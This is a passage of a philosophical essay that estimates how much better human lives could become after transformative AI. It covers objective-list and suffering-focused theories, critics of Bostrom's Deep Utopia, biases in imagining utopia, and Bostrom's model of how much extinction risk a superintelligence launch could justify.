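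Whether these goods can grow without limit depends partly on how we count them. With 16 waking hours a day, a person could give 10 friends about an hour and a half each, but 100 friends would get less than ten minutes each. Improving friendships would therefore be easier than adding more. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that friendship, love and art may have very high upper limits, as pleasure may. The quantity of knowledge has no obvious limit, but memorising the position of every grain of sand on a beach would do little for a person. Knowledge seems to matter when it involves understanding something important, and the supply of important truths that a human mind can grasp may be finite.

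The ceiling also depends on how the goods combine. Suppose we score each life on pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement. The life of bliss gets 10 for pleasure and 0 for the rest, while the active life gets 1 for pleasure and 2 for each of the others.

| | Life of bliss | Active life |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the scores | 10 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 10 | 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| Multiplying the scores | 10 × 0 × 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |

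If we add the scores, enough pleasure can make up for a lack of all the other goods, so a list that includes pleasure has a ceiling at least as high as a hedonist's. If we multiply them, pleasure alone is worth nothing, and a very good life has to be good in every respect. Moorhouse and MacAskill find something like multiplication plausible, pointing out that someone with everything going right except for severe depression may be closer to the median life than to the best lives. Strict multiplication goes too far, since it implies that someone with no friends gains nothing from a cure for toothache. But some dependence between the goods seems likely, and it would make the highest levels of welfare much harder to reach.

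### When AI does everything better

An AI that outperforms people at everything could reduce the value of what they achieve. When a doctor approves a diagnosis that an AI made, the patient may benefit just as much, but the doctor has done less. Philosophers have called this loss an "achievement gap" (Scripter, 2026, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*). Some add a "striving gap", because the doctor no longer has to make the effort.

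People could decline AI's help and do the work themselves, but on Kauppinen's account of practical success, that may not be enough. He thinks success requires a goal valuable enough to justify the effort, competent pursuit of it, and a result due partly to the person's own competence. Suppose the illustrative person spends ten years finding a treatment for a rare disease when an AI could have found it in an afternoon. She may have worked brilliantly, and the result may be entirely hers. But the treatment no longer justifies ten years of effort, and it would be wrong to make patients wait while she looked for it.

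*All Play and No Work?* (2025) argues that this threat extends to science, philosophy and art, work in which many people find meaning. If AI reduces the incentive to do such work, people may lose the skills it requires. Even if they keep doing it, the existence of better AI systems would undermine the value of what they do. The paper concludes that this gives us some reason to slow AI development.

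The argument is more convincing for discovery than for activities with other aims. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman recalls growing up believing that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. He loved the heroes of polar exploration, such as Roald Amundsen, who reached the South Pole in 1911, but knew that geographical discovery was already over. Someone who skis to the Pole today may show as much courage as Amundsen, but she can't be the first to get there. By contrast, people still enjoy chess and admire human champions, even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s.

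Some philosophers therefore hope that games can replace work. Bernard Suits argued in 1978 that people in utopia would spend their time playing games. In a game, people accept rules that make a task harder than it needs to be, as golfers do when they use a club instead of carrying the ball to the hole. Because the challenge is the purpose, a machine that puts the ball in the hole more efficiently can't replace playing. Danaher, in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, welcomes automation because he thinks work is bad for people, and also defends a life of games.

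*All Play and No Work?* rejects this utopia of games. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Work, Play, Reality* calls the claim that games are valuable mainly for achievement rather than play deeply contestable. A perfectionist who thinks achievements need a worthwhile goal might say that golf is fun but no substitute for curing a disease, because getting a ball into a hole isn't important.

### "Deep Utopia" and its critics

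In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers an extreme case in which people develop superintelligence safely, use it well and enter a "post-instrumental" condition, where no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom regards the loss of paid work as a fairly superficial problem that could largely be solved by a culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. Bostrom is more concerned that effort might become pointless in private life too. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their body overnight, or to study if an AI could edit knowledge into their brain.

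The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility, one of which is pleasure. In the worst case, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, people can't think of anything to do and live in perfect bliss forever. The same technology could make them feel that their lives are full of meaning. The reviewer worries that these feelings might be mistaken, and that some people would see them as cheating. This defence should satisfy a hedonist, but it does little to reassure anyone who thinks a life of bliss lacks something.

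Richer experience is a better answer for them. With an improved mind, the illustrative person could appreciate art and scientific truths that are beyond her now. If she ran out of interesting art, Bostrom suggests that she could adjust her standards and learn to care about finer distinctions. He adds that small pleasures renew themselves, so her 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. The tea example is persuasive, but adjusting her standards is less so because it changes what interests her, which is uncomfortably close to what the engineers did with the soup.

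People also do many things for their own sake. The blogger Daniel Smith lists some of Bostrom's suggestions, including birdwatching, building sandcastles and witty banter. A machine that builds better sandcastles wouldn't spoil a child's afternoon on the beach, because nobody needed the sandcastle. This defence depends least on what AI can do, but a perfectionist might think such activities add little to a good life because their ends are trivial.

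People who want a serious goal could adopt an artificial purpose, such as climbing Mount Everest without help. Helicopters can already take people up the mountain, but climbers don't feel that this makes their own efforts pointless. According to Hammerton, Bostrom also imagines AI systems designing challenges that make full use of people's improved abilities.

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer doubts that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift next year, and a contest would only show who had missed a training session. Athletes in robot bodies would win by having better robots. This is a strong objection to sport as a contest but a weaker one to personal challenges, since thousands of people run marathons with no chance of winning and a good idea of how long they will take. The reviewer is more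 enthusiastic about Bostrom's passing suggestion that some areas could lack utopia's protections, so climbers there would face real danger. Someone would then have to decide whether to rescue a climber who falls into a crevasse and changes her mind.

Bostrom's remaining defence is social entanglement, where people want something that only a particular person can provide. An AI can make a finer scarf than a woman can, but it can't make one that she knitted for her brother. In another example, which the reviewer finds gimmicky, one person promises to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to help. More natural examples include keeping a promise to a grandmother and taking part in religious rituals, since a robot can't fast on someone else's behalf. The reviewer replies that if a superintelligence worked out which religion was true, going to church might feel like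 doing one's taxes.

Ordinary relationships seem to be the best defence against losing our purpose to AI. A boy in a school play wants his own mother in the audience, even if machines would applaud more enthusiastically. Her presence has a purpose that doesn't depend on her being better than an AI at anything. It would lose that purpose only if he came to prefer the company of machines, and better technology could make that more likely.

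Hammerton points out that even if these defences succeed, Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh extraordinary pleasure against a loss of meaning. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce value in the world, which people in a post-instrumental world couldn't do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good wouldn't be enough. Hammerton thinks that Bostrom offers at least one plausible theory on which it would be enough, but that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory systematically against its rivals.

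Critics also disagree about how much purpose matters. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), another review, criticizes Bostrom for focusing on the values of people like himself, academics in rich Western societies. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and someone who lived for millions of years would probably change her mind about purpose more than once.

Scripter argues that other sources of meaning don't make up for losing the one a person has. People build their identities and friendships around particular work over many years, so a carpenter of 55 who loses his trade can't recover what it meant to him by joining a choir, even if singing is just as worthwhile. Scripter limits this claim to the transition, when some people have lost their jobs and others still have them, and it doesn't apply to someone who grew up without needing to work. But the illustrative person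 is alive now and has a job, so the claim applies to her.

Suppose that achievement is currently worth *a* units a day to her, on top of the +10 from how her hours feel, and that AI takes all of it away. With her suffering and drudgery gone, she goes from 10 + *a* to 16, so she is worse off if *a* is more than 6. If her mood also improves and she reaches +24, she is worse off only if *a* is more than 14, which exceeds the +10 she now gets from how her hours feel. Few people value achievement that much, but a figure above 6 isn't absurd for someone devoted to her work. For such a person, even the minimum gain depends on finding something still worth doing.

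### When the best possible state is the absence of suffering

Some philosophers think no life can be better than one without suffering. On these minimalist accounts, happiness, friendship and achievement matter only because they prevent or relieve something bad. The illustrative person's 13 good hours count as 0 and her three unpleasant ones as −1 each, for a daily total of −3. If the unpleasant hours become neutral, she reaches 0, the best possible score. The lower and upper bounds are then close, differing only by whatever grief and discomfort a cautious estimate leaves in place.

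The life of bliss and the life of engineered contentment both score 0. The active life scores slightly less, because raising two children involves some bad nights.

Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, explores the idea that happiness is the absence of suffering, and argues more broadly for putting suffering first. He asks readers to imagine walking past a house where someone is in torment, and suggests that hardly anything would seem more important than stopping it if they could do so at no risk to themselves. He also suggests that few people would accept a hundred dollars if it meant someone else suffered an hour of the worst imaginable torture. Vinding says he used to be a classical utilitarian who counted happiness and suffering equally, and hadn't noticed how much of his concern for happiness was really a concern to reduce suffering.

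The strongest argument for minimalism builds on this difference in urgency. A man reading quietly in his garden, with no pain and no unmet longing, doesn't seem to have a problem, even if he could perhaps be ecstatic instead. Similarly, many people think there is a strong reason not to create a miserable person but no comparable reason to create a happy one. Minimalists explain both judgments with the simple claim that happiness has no value of its own.

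The strongest reply comes from choices within a single life. A woman who walks through cold rain to hear a concert seems right to think the music is worth the discomfort. A minimalist can say she would have been miserable at home, but that isn't always true. Suppose she can either sleep dreamlessly through the evening or stub her toe on the way to an evening of laughing with friends, and neither choice has later effects. A minimalist has to say that sleep is better for her, which is very hard to believe. The torture example doesn't support the minimalist here, because in that case one person suffers while another gets the money. It may show that we shouldn't make someone suffer for other people's benefit, but not that the benefits are worth nothing to those who receive them.

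Views that only give suffering more weight avoid this problem. Vinding notes that people can consider happiness and meaning great in themselves and still deny that they justify more extreme suffering. He also distinguishes his main claim, that reducing suffering should come first in practice, from the stricter view that minimising suffering is all that matters. If each unit of suffering counts ten times as much as a unit of happiness, the illustrative person's day is now worth

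13 − (10 × 3) = −17

Making her unpleasant hours neutral raises her total to +13, a gain of 30 units, and making them ordinarily good raises it to +16, a gain of 33. Her best possible day is still worth 24 × *V*, because happiness still counts. Extra weight on suffering therefore raises the minimum gain without reducing the value of her best possible day, whereas minimalism removes nearly all the possible gain above the minimum.

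The table compares the theories for the illustrative person. The minimum gain is how many units she gains a day when her three unpleasant hours become neutral or ordinarily good.

| Theory | Minimum gain | What sets the ceiling | Distance between the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 3 to 6 | The best experience she could have | Unknown, possibly enormous |
| Satisfying the largest share of any desires | About 3 to 6, if she wants to be rid of the bad hours | Having every desire satisfied | Small, because she can change her desires |
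| Satisfying desires that she would endorse now | About 3 to 6 | What she is able to value now | Large only if her values extend far beyond her present life |
| Objective lists and perfectionism | 3 to 6, minus any loss of achievement | How far pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement can grow, and how they combine | Probably large, but smaller if AI makes achievement worthless |
| Suffering counts ten times as much as happiness | 30 to 33 | The best experience she could have | Unknown, possibly enormous |
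| Minimalism | 3 | A life without suffering | Almost none |

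## Correcting for the difficulty of imagining a much better world

To judge whether a life of bliss lacks something, or whether an hour could ever be worth more than +10, people have to imagine that life or that hour, and they aren't good at it. Most people want the individual improvements a better world would contain, yet dislike that world when they hear it described as a whole.

### Liking the parts but not the whole

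In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky describes trying to measure how much different utopias appeal to people. He looked for social scientists who had studied the question but found only a small field rooted in literary criticism. Most of the descriptions he found were therefore very old or came from fiction. He tested the most appealing ones, and some he wrote himself, on several hundred people through Positly, an online survey service.

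No description averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale, but single features scored much higher. Karnofsky reports that "no one goes hungry", an end to violent conflict, and an end to discrimination by race or gender each averaged 4.5 or more.

The most popular description was about freedom. People in that world are free to do anything that doesn't interfere with someone else's life, and they can all afford the housing, education and entertainment they want. They have strong friendships and feel happy and fulfilled. The result surprised Karnofsky, because his respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left, and a utopia he had written around government "performed horribly". A reader of the full results noted that a version without the happiness and wealth still came third, but that the other utopias in the top five all emphasized abundance. It is therefore hard to tell how much respondents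 liked the freedom and how much they liked the abundance.

The averages also don't show how much people disagreed. If everyone answered with a whole number from 1 to 5, an average of 4.5 means that at least half of them gave the top score. An average of 3.8 could mean that nearly everyone mildly liked a utopia, or that 70 per cent would love to live there and gave it a 5, while 30 per cent gave it a 1.

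A complete description also gives people more to object to. Suppose a utopia has ten features, each person has a 90 per cent chance of liking each one, and their opinions of different features are unrelated. Only about 35 per cent of people (0.9¹⁰) will like all ten. If one disliked feature is enough to put someone off, most people will dislike the utopia even though each feature is popular.

The survey is weak evidence that a much better world would disappoint the people living in it, because respondents rated a paragraph about a world rather than the experience of living there, and people with other political views might have answered differently. Still, the winning description scored below 4 even though it said everyone was happy and fulfilled. Some respondents presumably didn't believe this, and others may have wanted something besides happiness.

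### Dull, homogeneous and alien

George Orwell complained in the 1940s that every effort to describe permanent happiness had failed. One of his examples was the Houyhnhnms in *Gulliver's Travels*, intelligent horses who have no human failings but are "remarkably dreary creatures", mainly concerned with avoiding fuss. Karnofsky agrees that utopias tend to sound dull, and thinks they also sound homogeneous and alien.

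Karnofsky uses *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, as an example. Members of a planned community work about four hours a day, choose where to work each morning, and spend the rest of their time on things like music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky grants that almost every sentence describes an improvement on most people's lives, but he can't help picturing fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. The picture gets worse with the details that the community raises the children, treats personal thanks as taboo, and has counsellors who help members follow a code of self-control.

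Descriptions of utopia seem dull partly because a happy decade makes a poor plot, even though it can be very good to live through. *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels avoid this problem by sending people from advanced civilisations to deal with hostile ones. But Karnofsky thinks plot is only part of the explanation, because people become close by getting through difficulties together and a lot of humour is at someone's expense. If a better world really had less friendship or laughter, an estimate of how good it is should subtract that loss.

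Utopias sound homogeneous because a writer has to show people doing something in particular, and no single way of life appeals to everyone. If readers imagine a whole population playing tennis, they suspect that someone is forcing people to play. Aldous Huxley draws heavily on this suspicion in *Brave New World* (1932), where the state engineers and raises all the children and monogamy has disappeared. One boy recalls that waiting almost four weeks for a girl he wanted felt horrible. An outsider claims the right to be unhappy, even after one of the rulers tells him that it comes with hardships including hunger, cancer and typhoid.

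Karnofsky suspects that almost any utopia turns into a dystopia if a writer describes it in enough detail. He is probably right that uniformity puts readers off, but the rulers in Huxley's *Brave New World* also condition people from birth, which is a good reason to dislike that world. Readers' revulsion is evidence against coercion, but it doesn't show that so much happiness would be bad if people were free. Karnofsky points out that attitudes to sex have become more casual since Huxley wrote, somewhat as he feared, but people can still choose monogamy. A change that sounds awful if it is forced on everyone may be harmless, or even good, if only some people choose it.

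Utopias sound alien partly because people value many things about their lives that they couldn't list, so any short description seems to leave something out. Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* goes further, arguing that the future would make us uncomfortable because it would be better, and that writers fail when they try to make utopia comforting and safe. This is a useful warning against treating discomfort as proof that something is wrong. But a terrible future would make us uncomfortable too, so the feeling doesn't help us tell good futures from terrible ones.

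### A range of worlds and a choice between them

Karnofsky responds by describing several worlds instead of one. The most conservative is the present world without a few obvious evils. In the most radical, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which many people would consider a dystopia. A world in between still has careers, rivalry and jealousy, but much more ambitious art. A "song" there might take the listener through fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a marriage that slowly falls apart, so that the music in a bar after the divorce has its full effect. A slightly more radical version adds emotional calm, so that people suffer less from failure and envy. Karnofsky admits that this sounds a little duller. He doesn't expect any of these worlds to satisfy readers completely, but he thinks each reader could find some point on the spectrum that would.

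Karnofsky also imagines a waiting room with a door to each of the four worlds. Everyone chooses a door and decides in advance how they can reconsider. Someone might choose to remember a pass code that brings her back at any time, or to forget the waiting room and find herself there again after ten years. People live long enough to try every door about twice, for 60 or 70 years each time, and anyone can design a new world and add a door. He finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, although he wouldn't say the same of any of the four worlds alone.

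A made-up example shows why choice could matter so much. Suppose three people would have these daily totals in three different worlds:

| | Quiet village | City of art and games | Life of calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +30 | +12 | +15 |
| Ben | +12 | +30 | +15 |
| Chloe | +9 | +12 | +30 |
| Average | +17 | +18 | +20 |

The average for all three can't exceed +20 if they have to live in the same world, but it is +30 if each chooses the world that suits them best. A survey that asks people to rate one world for everybody will therefore underestimate how well they could live if they could choose.

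The example assumes that people choose well and don't need each other's company. If Ana and Ben are married, either one of them gives up a favourite world or they live apart. Choice also protects people less behind the door to constant pleasure, because someone there may never use her pass code if she no longer wants anything else, even if she would have been better off in the city.

Robert Nozick similarly proposed a framework in which people could found communities and leave any they disliked. *What if AI development goes well*, a defence of describing ideal institutions for AI, quotes his list of people who would have trouble agreeing on one best life, among them Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and the Buddha. Such a framework avoids uniformity, but it is hard to picture because it leaves open how people would spend their days. Karnofsky regards this as a trade-off, in which adding detail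 makes the description dull and strange again.

### Pictures that are too small and pictures that are empty

Carlsmith makes a related distinction between concrete and sublime utopias. Concrete utopias describe life in specific, human terms. One of his friends, perhaps half joking, hopes to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. More serious examples usually resemble present life with fewer problems, more of the best parts and different rules about property or sex. Carlsmith worries that these visions are too small. He doesn't mind if they sound unappealing, since our ability to describe a perfect society is very weak evidence of how good a society could be.

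He illustrates this with a remark by Bostrom. Suppose the great apes had discussed whether to evolve into humans, and had listed having a lot of bananas as an advantage. Humans can have as many bananas as they like, but the apes would have left out music, mathematics and nearly everything else that people care about.

The example shows that a list of benefits can leave out the most important ones because its author can't conceive of them. It doesn't show how large the missing benefits are. The apes' list of drawbacks would have been incomplete too, since they couldn't have anticipated mortgages or the fear of a death forty years away. There is some reason to give unknown benefits more weight than unknown drawbacks, but only if people in the better world can refuse what they dislike. Someone who can decline a new kind of experience loses little if it turns out badly and gains if it turns out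 well.

Sublime utopias stress how far the future lies beyond our understanding. Carlsmith compares two ideas of heaven. In one, angels sing hymns and people see their families again. In the other, heaven is eternal union with God in perfect love, which a finite mind can't comprehend. The second version gives people less to object to, but also much less to want. Bostrom's letter from the future tries to solve this problem by starting with moments that readers remember, which gives them a sense of what kinds of change would be better even if they can't picture the resulting future.

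Estimates based on a concrete utopia are therefore likely to be too low. A sublime utopia may be too vague to yield any estimate, because "unimaginably good" could equally describe a day after transformative AI worth +30 or one worth +3,000.

### Errors that make estimates too low

Status quo bias probably makes people wary of a better world, as it makes them wary of the experience machine. In Weijers's experiments, the bias explained only part of people's reluctance to use the machine, so it may change some of their judgments about utopia but probably not most of them.

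People are also bad at affective forecasting, or predicting their own feelings. In a 1998 study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, students in California and the Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. They seem to have thought mostly about differences, such as the weather, and not enough about friends, coursework and other things that were much the same. Someone who imagines a world without necessary work may likewise think only about losing her job and forget that she would still have her family, her garden and her sense of humour.

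This error can also make estimates too high. A man with back pain may focus on it so much that he expects a cure to transform parts of his life that it would hardly affect. In affective forecasting, people exaggerate the effect of whatever they are thinking about, so the direction of the error depends on whether the description draws their attention to gains or losses.

People may also forget how good their best moments were. *What if AI development goes well* quotes a passage from *The Precipice* in which the philosopher Toby Ord writes that most peaks fade all too quickly as we settle into our routines and our memories dim, but he thinks we have seen enough to know that life can be far better than usual. The ratings in the Johns Hopkins psilocybin trial hadn't faded after 14 months, so forgetting may be a smaller problem than Ord and Bostrom think, at least for experiences that people have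 reason to revisit with researchers.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest another reason why estimates may be too low. We often think that life would be nearly perfect if we had one more thing, but when we get it, we notice how much else could improve. They think the same may happen with whole societies, which would find more to improve as they approached a future that had once seemed near-ideal. If so, we underestimate how much better the best world would be than the present one.

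Suppose the illustrative person always believes that the next attainable life is 90 per cent as good as life can get. When the next attainable life is +16, she puts the maximum at 16 ÷ 0.9, or about +18. Once she has +16 and can see a way to +24, she raises her estimate to about +27, and when +36 comes within reach, she raises it to +40. Her present +10 is more than half of the first estimate but only a quarter of the third.

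This pattern is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a comfortable, healthy world would be nearly as good as possible. But the feeling that there is room for improvement could be just as misleading. People may keep wanting more after reaching a real limit, because wanting more was useful to their ancestors whether or not it made them happier. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that the comparison could wrongly suggest that people will always notice what is missing. They accept that judgments about the future's value are especially open to bias, because experience and theory do little to constrain them.

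### Errors that make estimates too high

Superlatives are hard to test, and the best remedy is to ask what the illustrative person would give up. If a future hour is supposed to be a thousand times as good as an ordinary one, she should be willing to trade a thousand ordinarily good hours for it, which is about two months of her waking life. A writer who hesitates to claim that she would, or should, make this trade probably means less than a thousand times as good.

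Wishful thinking is another danger. People who are ill, lonely or tired of their jobs have reason to hope that AI will soon fix everything, as do people who have devoted their careers to building it. *What if AI development goes well* considers the worry that a vision of the future could be so intoxicating that people abandon their usual safeguards. A vivid story can also make an outcome seem more likely or more valuable than the evidence justifies.

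Critics sometimes dismiss these hopes as "the rapture of the nerds" because they resemble the religious hope for heaven. Carlsmith replies that he is claiming nothing supernatural, only that brains can do more of whatever they do during people's best experiences. He adds that a real utopia would be a physical place with conflicts to settle, resources to share and limits on what it could achieve, and that nobody can promise perfection or eternity.

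He is right that the resemblance doesn't make the claim false. But people in many societies have believed in a coming paradise, whatever the state of their technology, so the fact that many people now find the idea compelling is weak evidence that it is true. The parts that look most like heaven, such as the end of every problem, also warrant more scepticism than an ordinary claim about curing depression.

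### Some checks on the imagination

It helps to judge changes one at a time before judging a whole world. The illustrative person can ask whether she would like to lose her back pain, then her paperwork, then her bad moods, and finally her need for sleep. At each step, she should imagine that the earlier changes have already happened, because some improvements are worth less in combination. Free evenings, for example, are worth less to someone who doesn't work. If each change makes her life better, the last life is better than the first, even if it would have sounded strange when described all at once. She also has to check that she would still be the same person by the end.

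The reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord proposed in 2006, helps detect attachment to the present. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to raise everyone's usual mood from +1 to +1.5 an hour, because people would become shallow. The test is to ask whether it would be good to lower it to +0.5. If she thinks that would be bad too, she must believe our present mood is at or near the best possible level, and she needs to explain why. That would be a surprising coincidence, especially as some people are much more cheerful than others and don't seem to live worse lives.

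Sometimes there is a good reason to oppose a change. A body temperature of 37°C is better than 34°C or 40°C because human enzymes and organs work best at about that temperature. Jo Cameron's burns are a good reason not to remove pain altogether. Bostrom and Ord also accept that a change may not be worth its risks or transition costs. The test requires people to give a reason other than familiarity for opposing a change, but it doesn't prove that the change would be good.

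They devised a second version to separate the drawbacks of changing from the value of the result. In their example, a chemical in the water supply threatens to lower people's intelligence, and doctors use gene therapy to raise it by the same amount. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the beginning unless they do something to prevent it. Few of us would want them to damage their own brains to prevent this. Similarly, if pollution had made everyone gloomier and a treatment had cancelled the effect, it would be odd to stop the treatment when the pollution cleared just to keep people from becoming more cheerful than before.

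Another check is to ask how someone from 1700 would judge life today. A farmer's wife who had buried several children would see at once that vaccines are good. She might be horrified that many people never go to church, that couples live together without marrying, and that women vote. A commenter on *What if AI development goes well* imagines a similar conversation with an educated European from 1,000 years ago, who would wonder how peasants could learn to read and why God hadn't punished a society that depends on lending at interest. Karnofsky thinks that someone from 300 years ago who lived through the changes one at a time might feel all right about them.

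Horror at the future is sometimes justified. A person from 1700 would have been rightly horrified by the trenches of the First World War. She might also notice real losses that we overlook, such as no longer knowing everyone in one's village. Our approval of the present is biased too, because we grew up with it. The comparison is most useful for deciding how much weight an objection deserves. Objections that depend on a mistaken belief, such as that women can't do intellectual work, deserve little weight, while those that identify a specific loss deserve more.

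Being unable to picture a change is different from having a reason to think it would be bad. If the illustrative person says that she would miss dreaming, she has identified a loss, and the estimated value of giving up sleep should be lower for her. If she says only that she can't imagine being awake all night, she has given no reason to change the estimate in either direction. Likewise, an experience that nobody can picture might be wonderful, but enthusiasts can't treat our inability to picture it as evidence that it would be.

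This rule affects some of her totals much more than others. The +16 and +24 consist of kinds of hours that she already has, so she only needs to imagine having more of them, though she could still be wrong about how such a life would feel after ten years. The maximum value of an hour, *V*, could depend entirely on experiences that nobody has had. She should therefore keep a wide range of values for *V*, without lowering the range because the high values sound strange or raising it because they sound magnificent.

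### Whether it is dangerous to think about utopia

The most serious objection to this kind of thinking is that some of the worst governments of the twentieth century promised a paradise and killed people who seemed to stand in its way. The philosopher Karl Popper called utopianism an "all too attractive theory" that leads to violence. According to Wolcott (2024), many liberals in the late 1940s took the horrors of fascism and Stalinism as a sign that utopian thinking was dangerous. Critics further to the left agreed about much of this history. *Utopia and Liberty* describes how the left-libertarian M. L. Berneri surveyed the ideal societies of the past in 1950 and concluded that most were too authoritarian to deserve to exist.

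A high estimate of how good life could become makes it easier to justify great harm in pursuit of it. A ruler who believes his plan will raise everyone's day from +10 to +10,000 could conclude that even a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, worth +100 on average, justifies destroying the lives people have now. Those lives could not be restored if his estimate of +10,000 turned out to be wrong.

Karnofsky opposes reasoning that the ends justify the means, but doesn't think only utopians reason this way. People also fight over present-day laws and policies because they believe the stakes are high. *What if AI development goes well* adds that people can treat a utopia as a possible destination rather than a fixed plan, and revise it when they think of something better.

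These replies don't remove the danger, because people who start with a provisional ideal can become fanatical about it. But estimating an upper bound is different from planning a society, and an estimate of how good lives could become gives nobody the right to impose those lives on others. Similarly, a doctor who estimates that a patient could live another thirty years doesn't gain the right to operate without her consent. The uncertainty about *V* is also a reason not to make such sacrifices, since a ruler who demands them is relying on a number that nobody knows.

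Popper advised fighting particular evils, such as poverty and disease, instead of pursuing an ideal society. This fits Karnofsky's survey, where people agreed far more about ending hunger than about any complete utopia. A government that followed Popper's advice could raise the illustrative person to +16 without deciding what an ideal life would be.

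## Using the bounds to weigh the risks of AI

Unlike government spending on better treatment of back pain, building superintelligence could risk everyone's life. People who expect wonderful lives afterwards may conclude that even a large risk is worth taking. Whether they are right depends partly on how good those lives would be, how long people would live, whose interests count, and how quickly the risk would fall if developers waited.

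### A rule for people now alive

In his model of when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe.

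The simplest version of the model offers two choices, to launch now or never. Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Let *q* be the quality of a year of life and *m* the yearly death rate, with 0 for life without superintelligence and 1 for life after a successful launch. If the death rate stays constant, people live for another 1 ÷ *m* years on average, just as someone rolling a die needs six rolls on average to get a six. Never launching therefore gives people *q*₀ ÷ *m*₀ quality-adjusted years on average, and launching gives them (1 − *x*) × *q*₁ ÷ *m*₁. Launching gives them more if

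*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Bostrom assumes 40 remaining years of life, so *m*₀ is 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5 per cent a year. For *m*₁ he uses the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives his figure of about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). At that rate, half of people would die within about 970 years, and a few would live for many thousands.

The figure of 1,400 years assumes that medicine stops ageing completely. Bostrom calls it conservative because most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents, and superintelligence might prevent many of those too. But if some part of ageing proves untreatable, the figure is far too high, so he also considers an increase from 40 years to only 60.

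The table applies the rule to three quality ratios for the illustrative person. The ratio is 1.6 if she loses her suffering and drudgery, 2.4 if her usual mood also improves, and 16 if each of her waking hours is worth ten ordinary ones, which nobody is known to have achieved. Each figure in the table is the highest risk of everyone dying at which launching would still raise her expected quality-adjusted life.

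| Quality ratio | 40 years left (no extension) | 60 years left | 1,400 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 97.1% |
| 1.6 | 37.5% | 58.3% | 98.2% |
| 2.4 | 58.3% | 72.2% | 98.8% |
| 16 | 93.8% | 95.8% | 99.8% |

Quality of life affects the threshold most when lifespan doesn't increase. In the first column, raising the quality ratio from 1 to 1.6 raises the threshold by 37.5 percentage points. In the last column, the same increase adds about one point, because under this rule a life 35 times as long already outweighs almost any risk.

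Very high ratios raise the thresholds only slightly in any column. Increasing the ratio from 16 to 1,600 raises the first threshold from 93.8 to 99.9 per cent and the last from 99.8 to 99.998 per cent. The maximum value of an hour, *V*, is the most uncertain number in the estimate of how good life could become, but here it hardly matters whether it is 10 or 1,000. It matters much more whether the modest gains are real and would last.

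The thresholds also depend on where the neutral point lies. If a neutral hour is half a unit better than she thought, removing her suffering and drudgery takes her from +2 to +8 instead of from +10 to +16. She still gains 6 units, but her ratio rises from 1.6 to 4, and the threshold without life extension doubles from 37.5 to 75 per cent.

The first column also suits people who think a life is complete after about seventy years and that further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. He suspects it appeals to people mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and bleak prospects, which rejuvenation would change. He may be right, but anyone who still holds the view after considering this needs a large improvement in quality of life to justify a large risk.

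### Waiting for safer AI

Developers could also launch later, after more work on safety. Waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, but some people die before they can benefit. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, and works out when a further delay would cost more expected life than it saved. Suppose that the risk is 50 per cent today and that life after a launch is longer but no better. His formula gives these results:

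| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

It makes sense to wait longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, and waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime if it improves very slowly. Judged by the average number of years left to people now alive, it can be optimal to wait and then launch at a 32 per cent risk of killing everyone. That gives them about 774 more years on average, compared with 700 if developers launch at once.

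The model makes waiting look more harmful than it is because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 remaining years, because real death rates start low and rise as people age. The model therefore overstates deaths in the first year of a delay by a factor of about three, which favours launching too early.

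Quality has a much larger effect on timing if people care less about the distant future. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3 per cent, so that a year of life counts for about 3 per cent less for each year people wait for it. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years lived now and the original 40 are worth about 18, so the extra length no longer outweighs everything else. The next table uses his formulas with this discount rate and a risk that falls by 5 per cent a year.

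| Quality ratio | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% | Best wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3 years | 24.4 years |
| 1.6 | 7.7 years | 16.9 years |
| 2.4 | 4.5 years | 13.7 years |
| 16 | Less than two weeks | 9.2 years |
| Unlimited | None | 8.5 years |

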